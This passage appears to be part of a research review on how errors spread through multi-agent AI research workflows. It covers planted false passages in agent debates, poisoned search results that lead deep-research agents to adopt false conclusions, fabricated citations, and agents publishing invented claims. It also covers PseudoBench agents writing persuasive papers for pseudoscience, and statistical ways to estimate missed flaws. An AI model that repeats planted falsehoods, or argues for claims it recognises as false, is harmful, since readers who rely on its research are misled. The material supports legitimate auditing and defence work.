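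In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion protects a group better than a majority vote among independent answers. Three agents debated questions about common sense, facts and morality after one, two or all three of them had read a passage that supported a wrong answer. No agent was told to deceive the others. For comparison, the researchers gave the passage to the same number of answerers in a group of three, all using the same model, and took the majority of their independent answers. They repeated this with three open-weight models.

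With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, when the debaters decided by voting, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models. Discussion gave the misled agent a chance to persuade agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or three agents had read the false passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points, or 29 if the last speaker's answer was final. Agents that had read the passage didn't always accept it, so discussion could still bring out the right answer. Even so, a debate among three misled agents was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had never seen the passage.

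When an agent without the passage disagreed with a colleague, it was no more likely to adopt the colleague's answer if that colleague had been misled. But misled agents disagreed with the others much more often, so they had more chances to change the others' answers. Colleagues also adopted the misled agent's answer far more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). In the tutoring workflow, this would be a reason to plant some flaws in the material of the agent that speaks last, as well as at the start.

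True information could also spread. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the damage of giving false passages to all three. This may be because the agents could tell which passage fitted the question, but the difference was smaller on the factual questions, and for one model there was none.

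### Chains that reduced errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything earlier agents had written, then wrote a new version of the answer. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and used reference facts and a judge model to score how poorly the claims were supported, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

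The score, where lower is better, fell by an average of 0.072 at each hand-over. In chains of three, it fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Of the individual claims the researchers followed, the next agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, kept 21% unchanged, amplified 7% and deleted 11%. About 4% were true claims that it distorted or needlessly removed.

Some of this improvement comes from the choice of models. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment matches the average for the first position in the chain, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for the third. GPT-5.3 must therefore have gone first every time and Llama last, so the main results don't separate the benefit of a hand-over from the benefit of switching to a model with better scores.

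In a smaller comparison, the researchers changed the order of the agents. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, whereas the same model scored about 0.42 when it went first. Chains that ended with Llama finished at about 0.27. Revising other agents' work seems to have helped, but roughly two-fifths of the total improvement probably came from ending with Llama.

An agent can improve this score by deleting doubtful claims or making them vaguer, and factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately, actually fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three. The score also depends partly on how closely a claim resembles a reference fact. "Results rose" and "results fell" are worded similarly, so a reversed finding might score fairly well unless the judge model flagged it.

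The agents in the two chain experiments also had different information. The models in *Hallucination Cascade* have presumably read many descriptions of photosynthesis, so a later agent can recheck a claim from memory. Their answers on photosynthesis and DNA scored best, at about 0.27, and those on black holes scored worst, at 0.49. A model is much less likely to remember one line of a company's accounts. Singh and Pawar's analyst also had to work only from the researcher's output, and their reviewer could check only whether the report was consistent with itself, so a false number that every agent had used consistently would pass.

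Access to sources can make up for missing knowledge. In an experiment without planted errors, Yu and colleagues used a model to select one agent and gave that agent retrieved evidence. This raised the group's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens (the units of text used to measure a model's workload). For two of the three models, it worked about as well as giving the evidence to every agent.

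Telling agents to be sceptical also has a measurable effect. Becker and colleagues repeated their debates with one added sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. It did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting when the passage was true or absent. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. That agent spoke only after the others had stated their final answers, which may be why its objections did not help.

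No experiment has varied the task, the agents' knowledge, their instructions and the metric one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the disagreement. The most likely explanation is that the receiving agent removes an error when it can recheck the claim, from memory or a source, and usually passes it on when it can't.

The results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Even without gates, 39% of the planted errors in Singh and Pawar's chain disappeared before the final report. In *Hallucination Cascade*, agents kept or amplified 29% of the claims that the researchers followed. The average quality of a group's work can therefore improve at every step while one false claim survives to the end. That improvement is probably what matters if the claim is a supporting detail, but it does little to help a safety assessment that depends on the claim.

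### From short questions to research

Most of these tasks had short answers that the experimenters already knew, and most of the agents could do little except read and write messages. A research agent may be able to open the cited study or rerun the analysis. Singh and Pawar describe the loss of checkable detail as almost irreversible, but that is true of their chain because later agents received only the previous agent's text. A workflow that keeps its sources and intermediate files still has the detail, but agents have to go back and check it. They often don't, even when they can, as the reviewers who never opened the cited papers showed.

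Research projects are also longer, so a false claim might pass through dozens of hand-overs, and agents might use it to decide which experiments to run next. None of these studies measured how an error affects the evidence that agents later collect. Longer projects also give agents more chances to discover the error, for instance when an experiment based on it fails, so the curves from chains of three or four agents can't simply be extended.

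Many of the models are old or small for late 2026, and current ones may check more carefully. The results also depend on which errors were planted. Singh and Pawar changed their dollar figures by at least 15%, and they expect their gates to catch fewer errors when the change is below 5%. Becker and colleagues used only false passages that two judge models had confirmed as supporting the wrong answer, and these did more damage than the average passage.

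A bad judgement would probably be harder to catch than a wrong number. If an agent wrongly claims that ten honesty tests are independent, the analyst may use that claim to calculate a very low probability of dishonesty, and the writer may report the probability without mentioning the assumption. The reviewer could then check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong. The finance chain lost checkable detail in the same way, but a gate there could compare each figure with a correct value. To program a gate for the independence claim, someone would first have to determine how far the tests depend on one another.

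Agents are also likely to share such judgements. A planted number usually enters through one agent's material, but agents that run on the same model may all be inclined to accept the independence claim without reading it anywhere. Nobody would then be left to outvote the mistake, much as when all of Yu and colleagues' agents received the error. If an auditor plants a bad judgement in one agent's notes and the others reject it, the auditor has tested the group only on a judgement that the others didn't already share.

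## Do research agents adopt fabricated sources and false findings?

In the previous experiments, agents mostly received false claims from one another. A research agent can also take a false claim from the material it reads, or invent a source for something it has already written. Suppose the writer agent in the tutoring example cites a 2023 study by Marsh as evidence that the method raises exam results. The citation could be wrong in three ways, and each requires a different check to detect.

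Marsh's study may not exist. A checker can look it up in a bibliographic database to see whether the authors, title, journal and year all belong to the same publication.

A cited study may exist but report that results fell when the sentence citing it says they rose. A database search will only confirm that the study is real, so the checker has to open it and compare the relevant passage with that sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors through a research system, describes a case nobody planted, in which an agent's made-up claim reached the reader with links to real articles that didn't contain it. Similarly, according to *Beyond fabrication*, most unsupported numbers in the papers it examined were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, so checking only that a number exists accepts almost all of them.

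Finally, Marsh may really have reported a rise that never happened. Checking that the study exists and that the writer quotes it correctly would not catch this error. The checker needs evidence from outside the study, such as the original exam records or an attempt to repeat the result, but in fuzzy research there may be no such evidence.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania in early 2024 and planted it online in two blog posts and two preprints, under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots began to describe the disease as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers also cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper that a peer-reviewed journal published and later retracted. Checking that those references existed would not have exposed the error, because the preprints were online.

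### Fabricated references that passed human review

Some of the best evidence on non-existent references comes from errors that nobody planted. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. It identified 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, about 1%, although three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted these citations by their main fault.

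| Main fault | Citations | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | Search for the publication |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | Compare every detail with one record |
| Working link or identifier for a different paper | 4 | Open the link and compare title and authors |
| Unfilled placeholder, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | Read the reference |
| Plausible title that matches no real work | 1 | Search for the title |

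Another 29 citations had a mismatched link or identifier as a secondary fault. A reviewer who clicked such a link and saw a real paper might have assumed the reference was fine.

Ansari's coding procedure assigned each citation both a primary and a secondary fault, which more or less guaranteed the finding the paper emphasizes, that every citation combined at least two faults. Only one person did the coding.

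The 100 citations also can't be used to calculate a catch rate for human reviewers, because all of them come from accepted papers. Nobody knows how many fabricated references reviewers noticed in rejected papers, and authors may have added some of the 100 after review. Many reviewers probably never looked up the references. A survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citation validity, found that 77% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The NeurIPS cases therefore show that fabricated references get through when nobody looks them up, but they provide little evidence of how hard such references are to detect.

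Software can do most of this checking. GPTZero's tool flagged the citations by searching the web and academic databases, and people then confirmed them. But this method could not have found real studies that authors had misrepresented. *BizSage* (2026) found only five invented references in the output of the research agent InternAgent-1.5, but about 40% of the agent's valid citations came from unrelated fields. An auditor who plants only invented references could therefore measure a high catch rate in a workflow that never opens its sources.

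Fabricated references can also spread. *GhostCite* found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS citations to an earlier preprint. The citation was corrected in later versions of that preprint, but Ansari suspects that a language model had learned the error from the uncorrected text.

### False findings among real search results

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested what agents do with a convincing source whose finding is false. The agent described earlier, which received fabricated files, was Google's Gemini Deep Research, whose online search the experimenters couldn't alter. Most of the experiment used two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. For these systems, the false documents appeared among ordinary search results.

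The experimenters created a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and checked all 100 conclusions by hand against authoritative records. In a task about modelling electric fields in chemistry, the false conclusion was that a well-known program had a new feature that solved the problem. The judge model's decisions about which reports had adopted a false conclusion matched human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

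With no false documents, none of the open-source systems' reports adopted a false conclusion. A single false document raised their average adoption rate to 54.7%. Adding more had little further effect, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of tasks with one file and in 54% with three.

Timing mattered much more than quantity. The average rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the system wrote its report. The agent can weigh an early document against everything it finds afterwards, but it does no further research after seeing a late one. The misled agents in Becker and colleagues' debates likewise had the most influence when they spoke last.

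A low adoption rate can also mean that the agent never saw the false document. For these runs, the rate is exactly the product of two others:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieves a false document × share of those tasks in which it adopts the conclusion

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker's rate was 72% × 76.4%, or 55%, and DeerFlow's was 94% × 80.9%, or 76%. Most of this difference arose because WebThinker retrieved the documents less often, rather than because it was more sceptical of them. With another model, Qwen3.5-397B, both systems retrieved the documents in nearly every task, and the difference came from what they did next. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) proposes a benchmark that records these steps separately, along with whether the agent verifies the claim and whether it later recovers.

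The experimenters tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable sources supported it. The other was an extra agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then corrected, qualified or removed the claims that failed this check.

| Defence | Adoption rate across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
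| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but combining them did not always help more. With Intern-S1-Pro, the combination left adoption at 62%, slightly higher than either defence alone. The final check was not fully independent, because the checking agent searched the same mixture of real and false documents as the original system and could find the false document again and take it as support.

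These scores measure only how often agents adopt false conclusions, so an agent that ignored every unfamiliar source would score a perfect 0% despite being useless for research. The runs without false documents can't reveal this problem, because an agent is very unlikely to reach such a specific false conclusion by itself. A better control would replace each false document with a similar one containing a true and equally unfamiliar finding, and measure how often the agent left it out. This would also show whether an instruction to verify lowers adoption partly by making agents discard sound evidence, as it may.

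The experimenters kept a document only if five language models with search tools all judged it false. Those five included the three models used to run DeerFlow and WebThinker. So these three models could recognize the documents as false when asked to verify them, but often adopted their conclusions when writing a report.

This selection also excluded false findings that would have fooled at least one of the five models, and agents could well adopt those more often. But agents that cross-check can do better than these did. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites work in which follow-up searches often diluted the effect of a single planted page.

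### False claims in a web that agents write themselves

Agents may also publish the false claims they come to believe, and other agents may then find them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 540 false claims about things that do not exist, such as the claim that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022.

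In the main experiment, six agents discussed each claim for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to promote it, and the other five had no assigned view. In each round, the agents searched a small simulated web, exchanged messages, and updated their private notes. The promoter also published a supporting article, as did any other agent that accepted the claim.

In a separate test without the discussion, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, received ten search results and had to give a single answer. It accepted 88.1% of the claims when one of the ten documents was fabricated, and at least 98.0% when five or more were. Without search results, it accepted 4.1%.

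A single article was usually enough for an agent to accept a claim, so repeated interaction could raise acceptance only a little. The next table shows how many of the Qwen3-8B agents without an assigned view accepted the claims after ten rounds, depending on what they could use. These agents saw three results per search.

| Available to the agents | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Web search | 85.0% |
| Web search and messages | 88.2% |
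| Web search, messages and private notes | 84.4% |
| Messages and private notes | 29.8% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Private notes | 6.6% |

Messages persuaded some agents that had no web access, but far less often than search results did. Letting the persuaded agents publish made little difference, as acceptance was still 83.1% when only the promoter could publish.

Discussion did matter in some cases, though the averages don't show it. In one trial, an agent running on GPT-5.5 found the promoter's article about the wristband, noticed that no other source mentioned the product, and answered that it was uncertain. In the next round, it received a message from another agent that accepted the claim, then accepted the claim too and published an article about the wristband. The message may have looked like corroboration, though one trial can't show that it caused the change.

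Newer models accepted fewer of the claims. Their average acceptance rates across three communication patterns were 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5. With Qwen3-8B as the promoter, the rates in a sample of 100 claims were lower, at 17.6%, 10.0% and 30.6%, respectively. The figures of 88.1% and 98.0% therefore describe one small model and should not be applied to research agents in general.

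The agents also probably could not have checked most of these claims. The researchers made sure that none of the 1,618 background pages mentioned the invented things, so at first no page contained a direct denial that the wristband existed. The search query was always the claim itself, and the agents saw only titles and excerpts, so they could not search for a list of Xiaomi's products or open the company's website. Accepting an article about a new wristband is hardly a serious lapse, although "uncertain" was the best available answer for an ordinary product.

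That excuse doesn't apply to every claim. The researchers classed 135 claims as impossible because they broke a rule of logic or mathematics, an explicit institutional rule, or a law of physics. One was about the largest prime number, which cannot exist. An agent could reject such claims by reasoning alone, but four Qwen models accepted them 82.4% of the time on average. These results are much better evidence of poor judgement than the wristband example.

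The attempts to correct the agents also suggest that missing evidence was part of the problem. A reminder to judge independently and assess other sources reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%. Adding one article that disputed each claim, after the promoter had stopped, reduced it to 57.1%. A notice telling every agent that the claim was false reduced it the most, to 27.8%, but nobody could send one in real research. In the deep research experiment, where agents had real sources to consult, an instruction to verify worked considerably better than the reminder, although the models and tasks also differed.

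Stopping the promoter without adding any correction changed acceptance by less than one percentage point. The promoter's articles stayed in the simulated web, so the agents had the same evidence as before.

### Failing to detect a false claim, or agreeing to argue for it

*PseudoBench* (2026) asked agents to develop each of 200 pseudoscientific claims into a full research paper with code and figures, whereas the agents in the two experiments above had a question to answer. One task was to invent a perpetual motion machine. The benchmark tested seven agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

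Agents rarely refused outright (0% to 4% of tasks). In another 1.5% to 13.4%, the agent wrote a paper that rejected or thoroughly corrected the claim, which *PseudoBench* calls an implicit refusal. The highest "resistance" score was 27.4%.

A judge model rated each paper's formal quality, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness. The resistance score is 100 minus the average of those ratings, so it is not a catch rate. An excellent paper that refuted the claim could score 100 for quality and 0 for the other two, giving it a resistance score of only 67. A badly formatted paper that endorsed the claim would gain resistance points for its poor quality.

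A more serious difficulty is that the agents were instructed to choose methods and arguments that favoured the claim, and not to weaken it or turn the task into an external check of its truth. An agent that recognised perpetual motion as impossible but followed these instructions would produce much the same paper as one that believed it was possible.

The experimenters addressed this by giving Codex the same 200 claims with a neutral prompt that omitted those instructions. Implicit refusals rose from 14 papers (7.0%) to 97 (48.5%). The papers' formal quality hardly changed, but their average persuasiveness fell from 74.2 to 19.7. So for at least 83 of the claims, the original result seems to reflect willingness to comply more than failure to detect the problem.

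The other 103 papers are harder to interpret. *PseudoBench* describes them as supporting pseudoscience, but a paper counted as an implicit refusal only if it received the lowest of five scores for preserving the claim. A paper that substantially weakened the claim could receive the second-lowest score and still count as support. Some of the 103 may contain partial corrections. In others, the agent may not have recognised the problem, or may still have treated defending the claim as its job.

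*PseudoBench* uses claims so absurd that no serious expert would defend them, so there is unusually little doubt about its answer key. With a less clear-cut claim, such as that ten honesty tests are independent, an agent might reasonably defer to the person who assigned the work. To find out whether the agent had noticed a problem, an auditor could ask the same model, in a separate session with no paper to write, whether the claim is sound. If the model objects there but defends the claim in its paper, the auditor should look first at the instructions for an explanation.

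## Can the catch rate be turned into a count of the errors nobody planted?

A catch rate describes flaws the auditor already knew about, but people who rely on the finished research would rather know how many natural flaws remain in it.

Software engineers have a simple formula for estimating that number, which they usually credit to Harlan Mills. Suppose an auditor plants S flaws in a piece of work and the reviewers catch s of them. In the same review, they also find n natural flaws. If they find natural flaws as readily as planted ones, they have found the same share of both, so n/N = s/S, where N is the unknown number of natural flaws. Rearranging gives

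N = nS/s

If the reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted flaws and also find 12 natural ones, the estimated total number of natural flaws, N, is 12 × 40/30, or 16. They have already found 12 of those 16, so about 4 are still in the work.

A course page from Simon Fraser University, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, sets the same problem with larger numbers. Testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, which implies 300 real faults in total, 81 of them still in the program. The 27 planted faults they missed are still there too, and the page quotes a warning about the risk of leaving them in.

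Only real flaws should count towards n. If 4 of the 12 natural flaws are false alarms, the estimate drops from 16 to about 11. A model's count is a poor substitute for checking each flaw, because the prompt can affect the count. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 the correct number of errors raised its score for counting them from 0.58 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

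### If natural flaws are harder to find

The formula assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, and the audit's own results can't confirm this. Every row of the next table fits the same audit result, in which reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted flaws and find 12 natural ones.

| Actual catch rate for natural flaws | Natural flaws in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 1 |
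| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 |
| 10% | 120 | 108 |

If the reviewers catch only 30% of natural flaws, they have missed 28, seven times as many as the formula gives. Overestimating the catch rate by 20 percentage points causes a larger error when natural flaws are harder to find. Assuming a rate of 70% when the true rate is 50% makes the estimate about 7 flaws too low, but assuming 30% when the true rate is 10% makes it 80 too low.

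Natural flaws also differ in how hard they are to catch. Suppose the work contains 12 easy flaws, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 12 hard ones, which they catch 10% of the time. On average they will find about 11 easy flaws and 1 hard one. The total is 12 again, but this time they have missed another 12, nearly all of them hard. A second group of equally good reviewers would find only about two more, which could easily make the work look almost free of flaws.

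The formula still works despite this variety if the planted flaws have the same mix of easy and hard as the natural ones. Reviewers would then catch about half of the planted flaws, and the formula would correctly give 24. But to match the mix, the auditor would have to know it for all the natural flaws, including those nobody has found.

In an early software study, *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, Knight and Ammann (1985) tested the assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. They made 408 altered versions, each with one planted error, and measured how hard an error was to find by the average time before it made the program fail.

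Their later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports that some planted errors and some natural ones were very hard to find. They took this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. The support is fairly weak, because two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still have very different averages.

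Two other assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one, so planting errors could change the number of natural errors that the researchers were trying to estimate. Knight and Ammann still thought that error seeding could be useful if the underlying model took these results into account. However, they measured difficulty by running programs until they failed, and there is no equivalent test for a doubtful interpretation in a research report. Finding out whether planted flaws in AI research resemble natural ones requires separate evidence.

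### How much can forty seeds establish?

Even if planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, 40 seeds give only a rough catch rate. For 30 catches out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86% (using the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples). Dividing the 12 natural flaws the reviewers found by each of these rates gives a total of between 14 and 20, so they may have missed from 2 to 8.

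That range covers only the uncertainty about the catch rate. Chance also affects how many natural flaws the reviewers find. Even if the auditor knew that the catch rate was exactly 75%, finding 12 natural flaws would be compatible with any total from 12 to about 22. With both kinds of uncertainty, the auditor can't distinguish between work with no flaws left and work with ten.

If the reviewers catch every seed, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed errors, but reviewers who miss some flaws can also get a perfect score by chance. If they miss a share m of flaws like the seeds, their chance of catching all S seeds is (1 − m)^S, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/S. Statisticians use this value as an upper limit on the miss rate and call it the rule of three. With 40 catches out of 40, the reviewers could still be missing up to about 7.5% of such flaws. To bring the limit down to 1%,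 the auditor would need about 300 seeds without a single miss.

These calculations treat every seed as a separate trial. Suppose the auditor instead plants the 40 seeds in ten runs, four to a run. In one run an agent may happen to open the original studies and catch all four, and in another it may skip them and miss all four. The results within a run are then correlated, and the auditor has learned less than the number 40 suggests. For runs with m seeds each and an average correlation of ρ between the results for two seeds in the same run, the effective number of seeds is

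effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With four seeds per run and a correlation of 0.3 between seeds in the same run, the effective sample size is 40/1.9, or about 21. The confidence interval for the catch rate widens to about 54% to 89%, and the estimated number of missed natural flaws ranges from about 2 to 10.

Using one seed per run avoids this problem, but testing the same seed repeatedly creates another. Fifty seeds tested ten times each give 500 results. If two results for the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, those 500 results carry as much information about the catch rate for flaws in general as 91 independent results would. More repetitions could never raise that number above 100, because they mostly show how hard these fifty seeds are to catch. Alharbi allowed for this by grouping the results by planted error, so that several reviews of the same error did not count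 as separate evidence. An auditor who wants a more precise catch rate should therefore usually add new seeds before repeating the old ones.

### Estimating from two reviewers' overlap

Another method, called capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. It comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. The larger the share with marks, the smaller the population is likely to be.

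The mathematician George Pólya suggested the same idea for proofreading in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives his argument. Suppose a text contains N errors. One proofreader finds each error with probability p, and the other with probability q. They should find about a = pN and b = qN errors. If they work independently, they should have about c = pqN errors in common. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c leaves N:

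N = ab/c

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws and reviewer B finds 18, with 15 found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 18/15, or 24. Together they find 23, so about one flaw remains unfound.

The formula is a form of error seeding in which each reviewer's discoveries serve as seeds for the other. A found 15 of B's 18 flaws, a catch rate of 83%. If A also found 83% of all the flaws, the 20 that A found imply a total of 24. These seeds are natural flaws, so the auditor doesn't need to imitate them. But they are also a selected group, because they include only flaws that B found.

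El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same estimate from a table with one unknown cell:

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 15 | 5 |
| A missed it | 3 | unknown |

If the reviewers work independently, the unknown number is 5 × 3/15, which is 1.

If the work also contains ten flaws that neither reviewer can see, such as places where it relies on an assumption they both take for granted, the true total rises to 34. A still finds 20, B still finds 18, and they still have 15 in common. The estimate therefore stays at 24, which implies that the reviewers missed one flaw when they missed 11.

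Flaws that are hard to find, but not invisible, can also make the estimate too low. Suppose both reviewers independently check work containing the 12 easy and 12 hard flaws described above. Each finds about 12, and they share about 10, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 15 instead of 24, because the reviewers' strong agreement on the easy flaws makes the work look almost fully checked.

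*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the capture-recapture method using data from real inspections of software requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

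A rough estimate can still help in deciding whether to inspect a document again. In simulations of two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, led to better decisions than never reinspecting. In the example above, it gives (21 × 19/16) − 1, or 23.9, almost the same as before. Chapman's version helps more when the overlap is small, and it still gives an answer when the reviewers found none of the same errors, where the original formula would divide by zero.

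Such estimates are hard to test because the tester has to know the true number of errors. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, reported that earlier researchers had tested them on documents with a known number of defects. Walia and Carver argued that the method also needed testing on naturally occurring defects before it was used in real development. Their data came from two inspections of requirements documents that students had written for a project.

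Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of errors. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found little overlap between the problems that AI and human reviewers raised in statistical analyses. One AI agent often found problems that a reviewer could evaluate only by reading and running the code, such as a program that ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity. Suppose such an agent finds 20 flaws, mostly in the code, and a person finds 18, mostly in the statistical reasoning, with 3 in common. The formula gives 120, even if the work contains only 40. The overlap may be small just because the reviewers looked in different places.

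False alarms push the estimate up too. If the five flaws that only A reported in the earlier example were all false alarms, the estimate would fall from 24 to 18. The auditor also has to decide when two differently worded objections describe the same flaw, and a mistake there changes the overlap. Objections to a wrong number are easier to match than vague complaints about how the evidence was interpreted.

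Another method estimates how often people will encounter an undiscovered error, instead of how many there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses the errors that users have met exactly once. If 5 of 100 encounters involved such errors, the chance that the next encounter involves a new one is, on average, at most about 5%. The method relies on these errors because a large number of them suggests that many others remain undiscovered. This works well for bugs that users eventually run into. But a mistaken assumption in a safety assessment may never produce an encounter that anyone recognises, and it would then add nothing to the estimate, however much it affected the conclusion.

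Data on discovered errors often can't rule out a very large number of undiscovered ones. *PROBE* (2026) analysed when maintainers fixed 2,445 bugs in 17 code repositories. It treats 2,445 as a lower bound on the number of bugs present at the start, and concludes that the data give no finite upper bound.

### Do different models miss the same errors?

The more blind spots the reviewers share, the more capture-recapture underestimates the number of errors. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that using models from different companies as reviewers often does little to make their mistakes independent.

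In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

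An estimate of missed flaws depends more on whether models fail on the same items than on whether they give the same wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured such shared failures in nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for seeds in shared runs also applies to judges with correlated errors. It gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

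The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. At this level of correlation, adding judges could not raise the effective number of judges above about 2.6.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set of these comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the effective number of independent judges was only 1.4. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt, had an effective number of about 3.5.

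To illustrate how this might affect a count of missed flaws, suppose the 0.56 correlation applies to two reviewers who each catch 75 of the 100 flaws in a body of research. They would have about 67 in common and would together find about 83, leaving 17 undetected. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 84, implying that only one was missed. The correlation comes from comparing answers rather than reviewing research, so the exact result is hypothetical.

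Models tend to make the same errors on other tasks too. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

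Some of this apparent dependence may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong and three good models all give the right answer, the test records three shared errors. This could matter a lot for models that are right over 90% of the time, because a few bad labels could account for a large share of their recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation among the open-weight judges hardly changed when they randomly altered up to 10% of the labels, but those judges made many more errors than models that accurate. In Kohli's study, the key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

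The evidence most relevant to research review is less precise. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts listed the limitations of published papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to emphasise the same limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones. If an auditor used two of these models for capture-recapture, the overlap between their lists could make the combined list look more complete than it was.

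Reviewers can be more independent when they work in different ways. Skepthical and Claude Code caught nearly uncorrelated sets of citation and numerical errors in astrophysics papers. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and the smaller open-weight ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

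A weaker reviewer may help to estimate missed flaws even if its catch rate is low. If it finds only ten flaws and the stronger reviewer missed four of them, those four are useful evidence about what the stronger reviewer overlooks. This works only if the weaker reviewer also finds hard flaws, since the stronger one will have found most of the easy ones.

### The error rate in work that nobody reviewed

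So far, the reviewers have read all of the work. A project that produces thousands of claims may have time to check only the most suspicious ones, and then needs to know how many errors are in the rest. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact formula for this:

error rate in unreviewed work = overall error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

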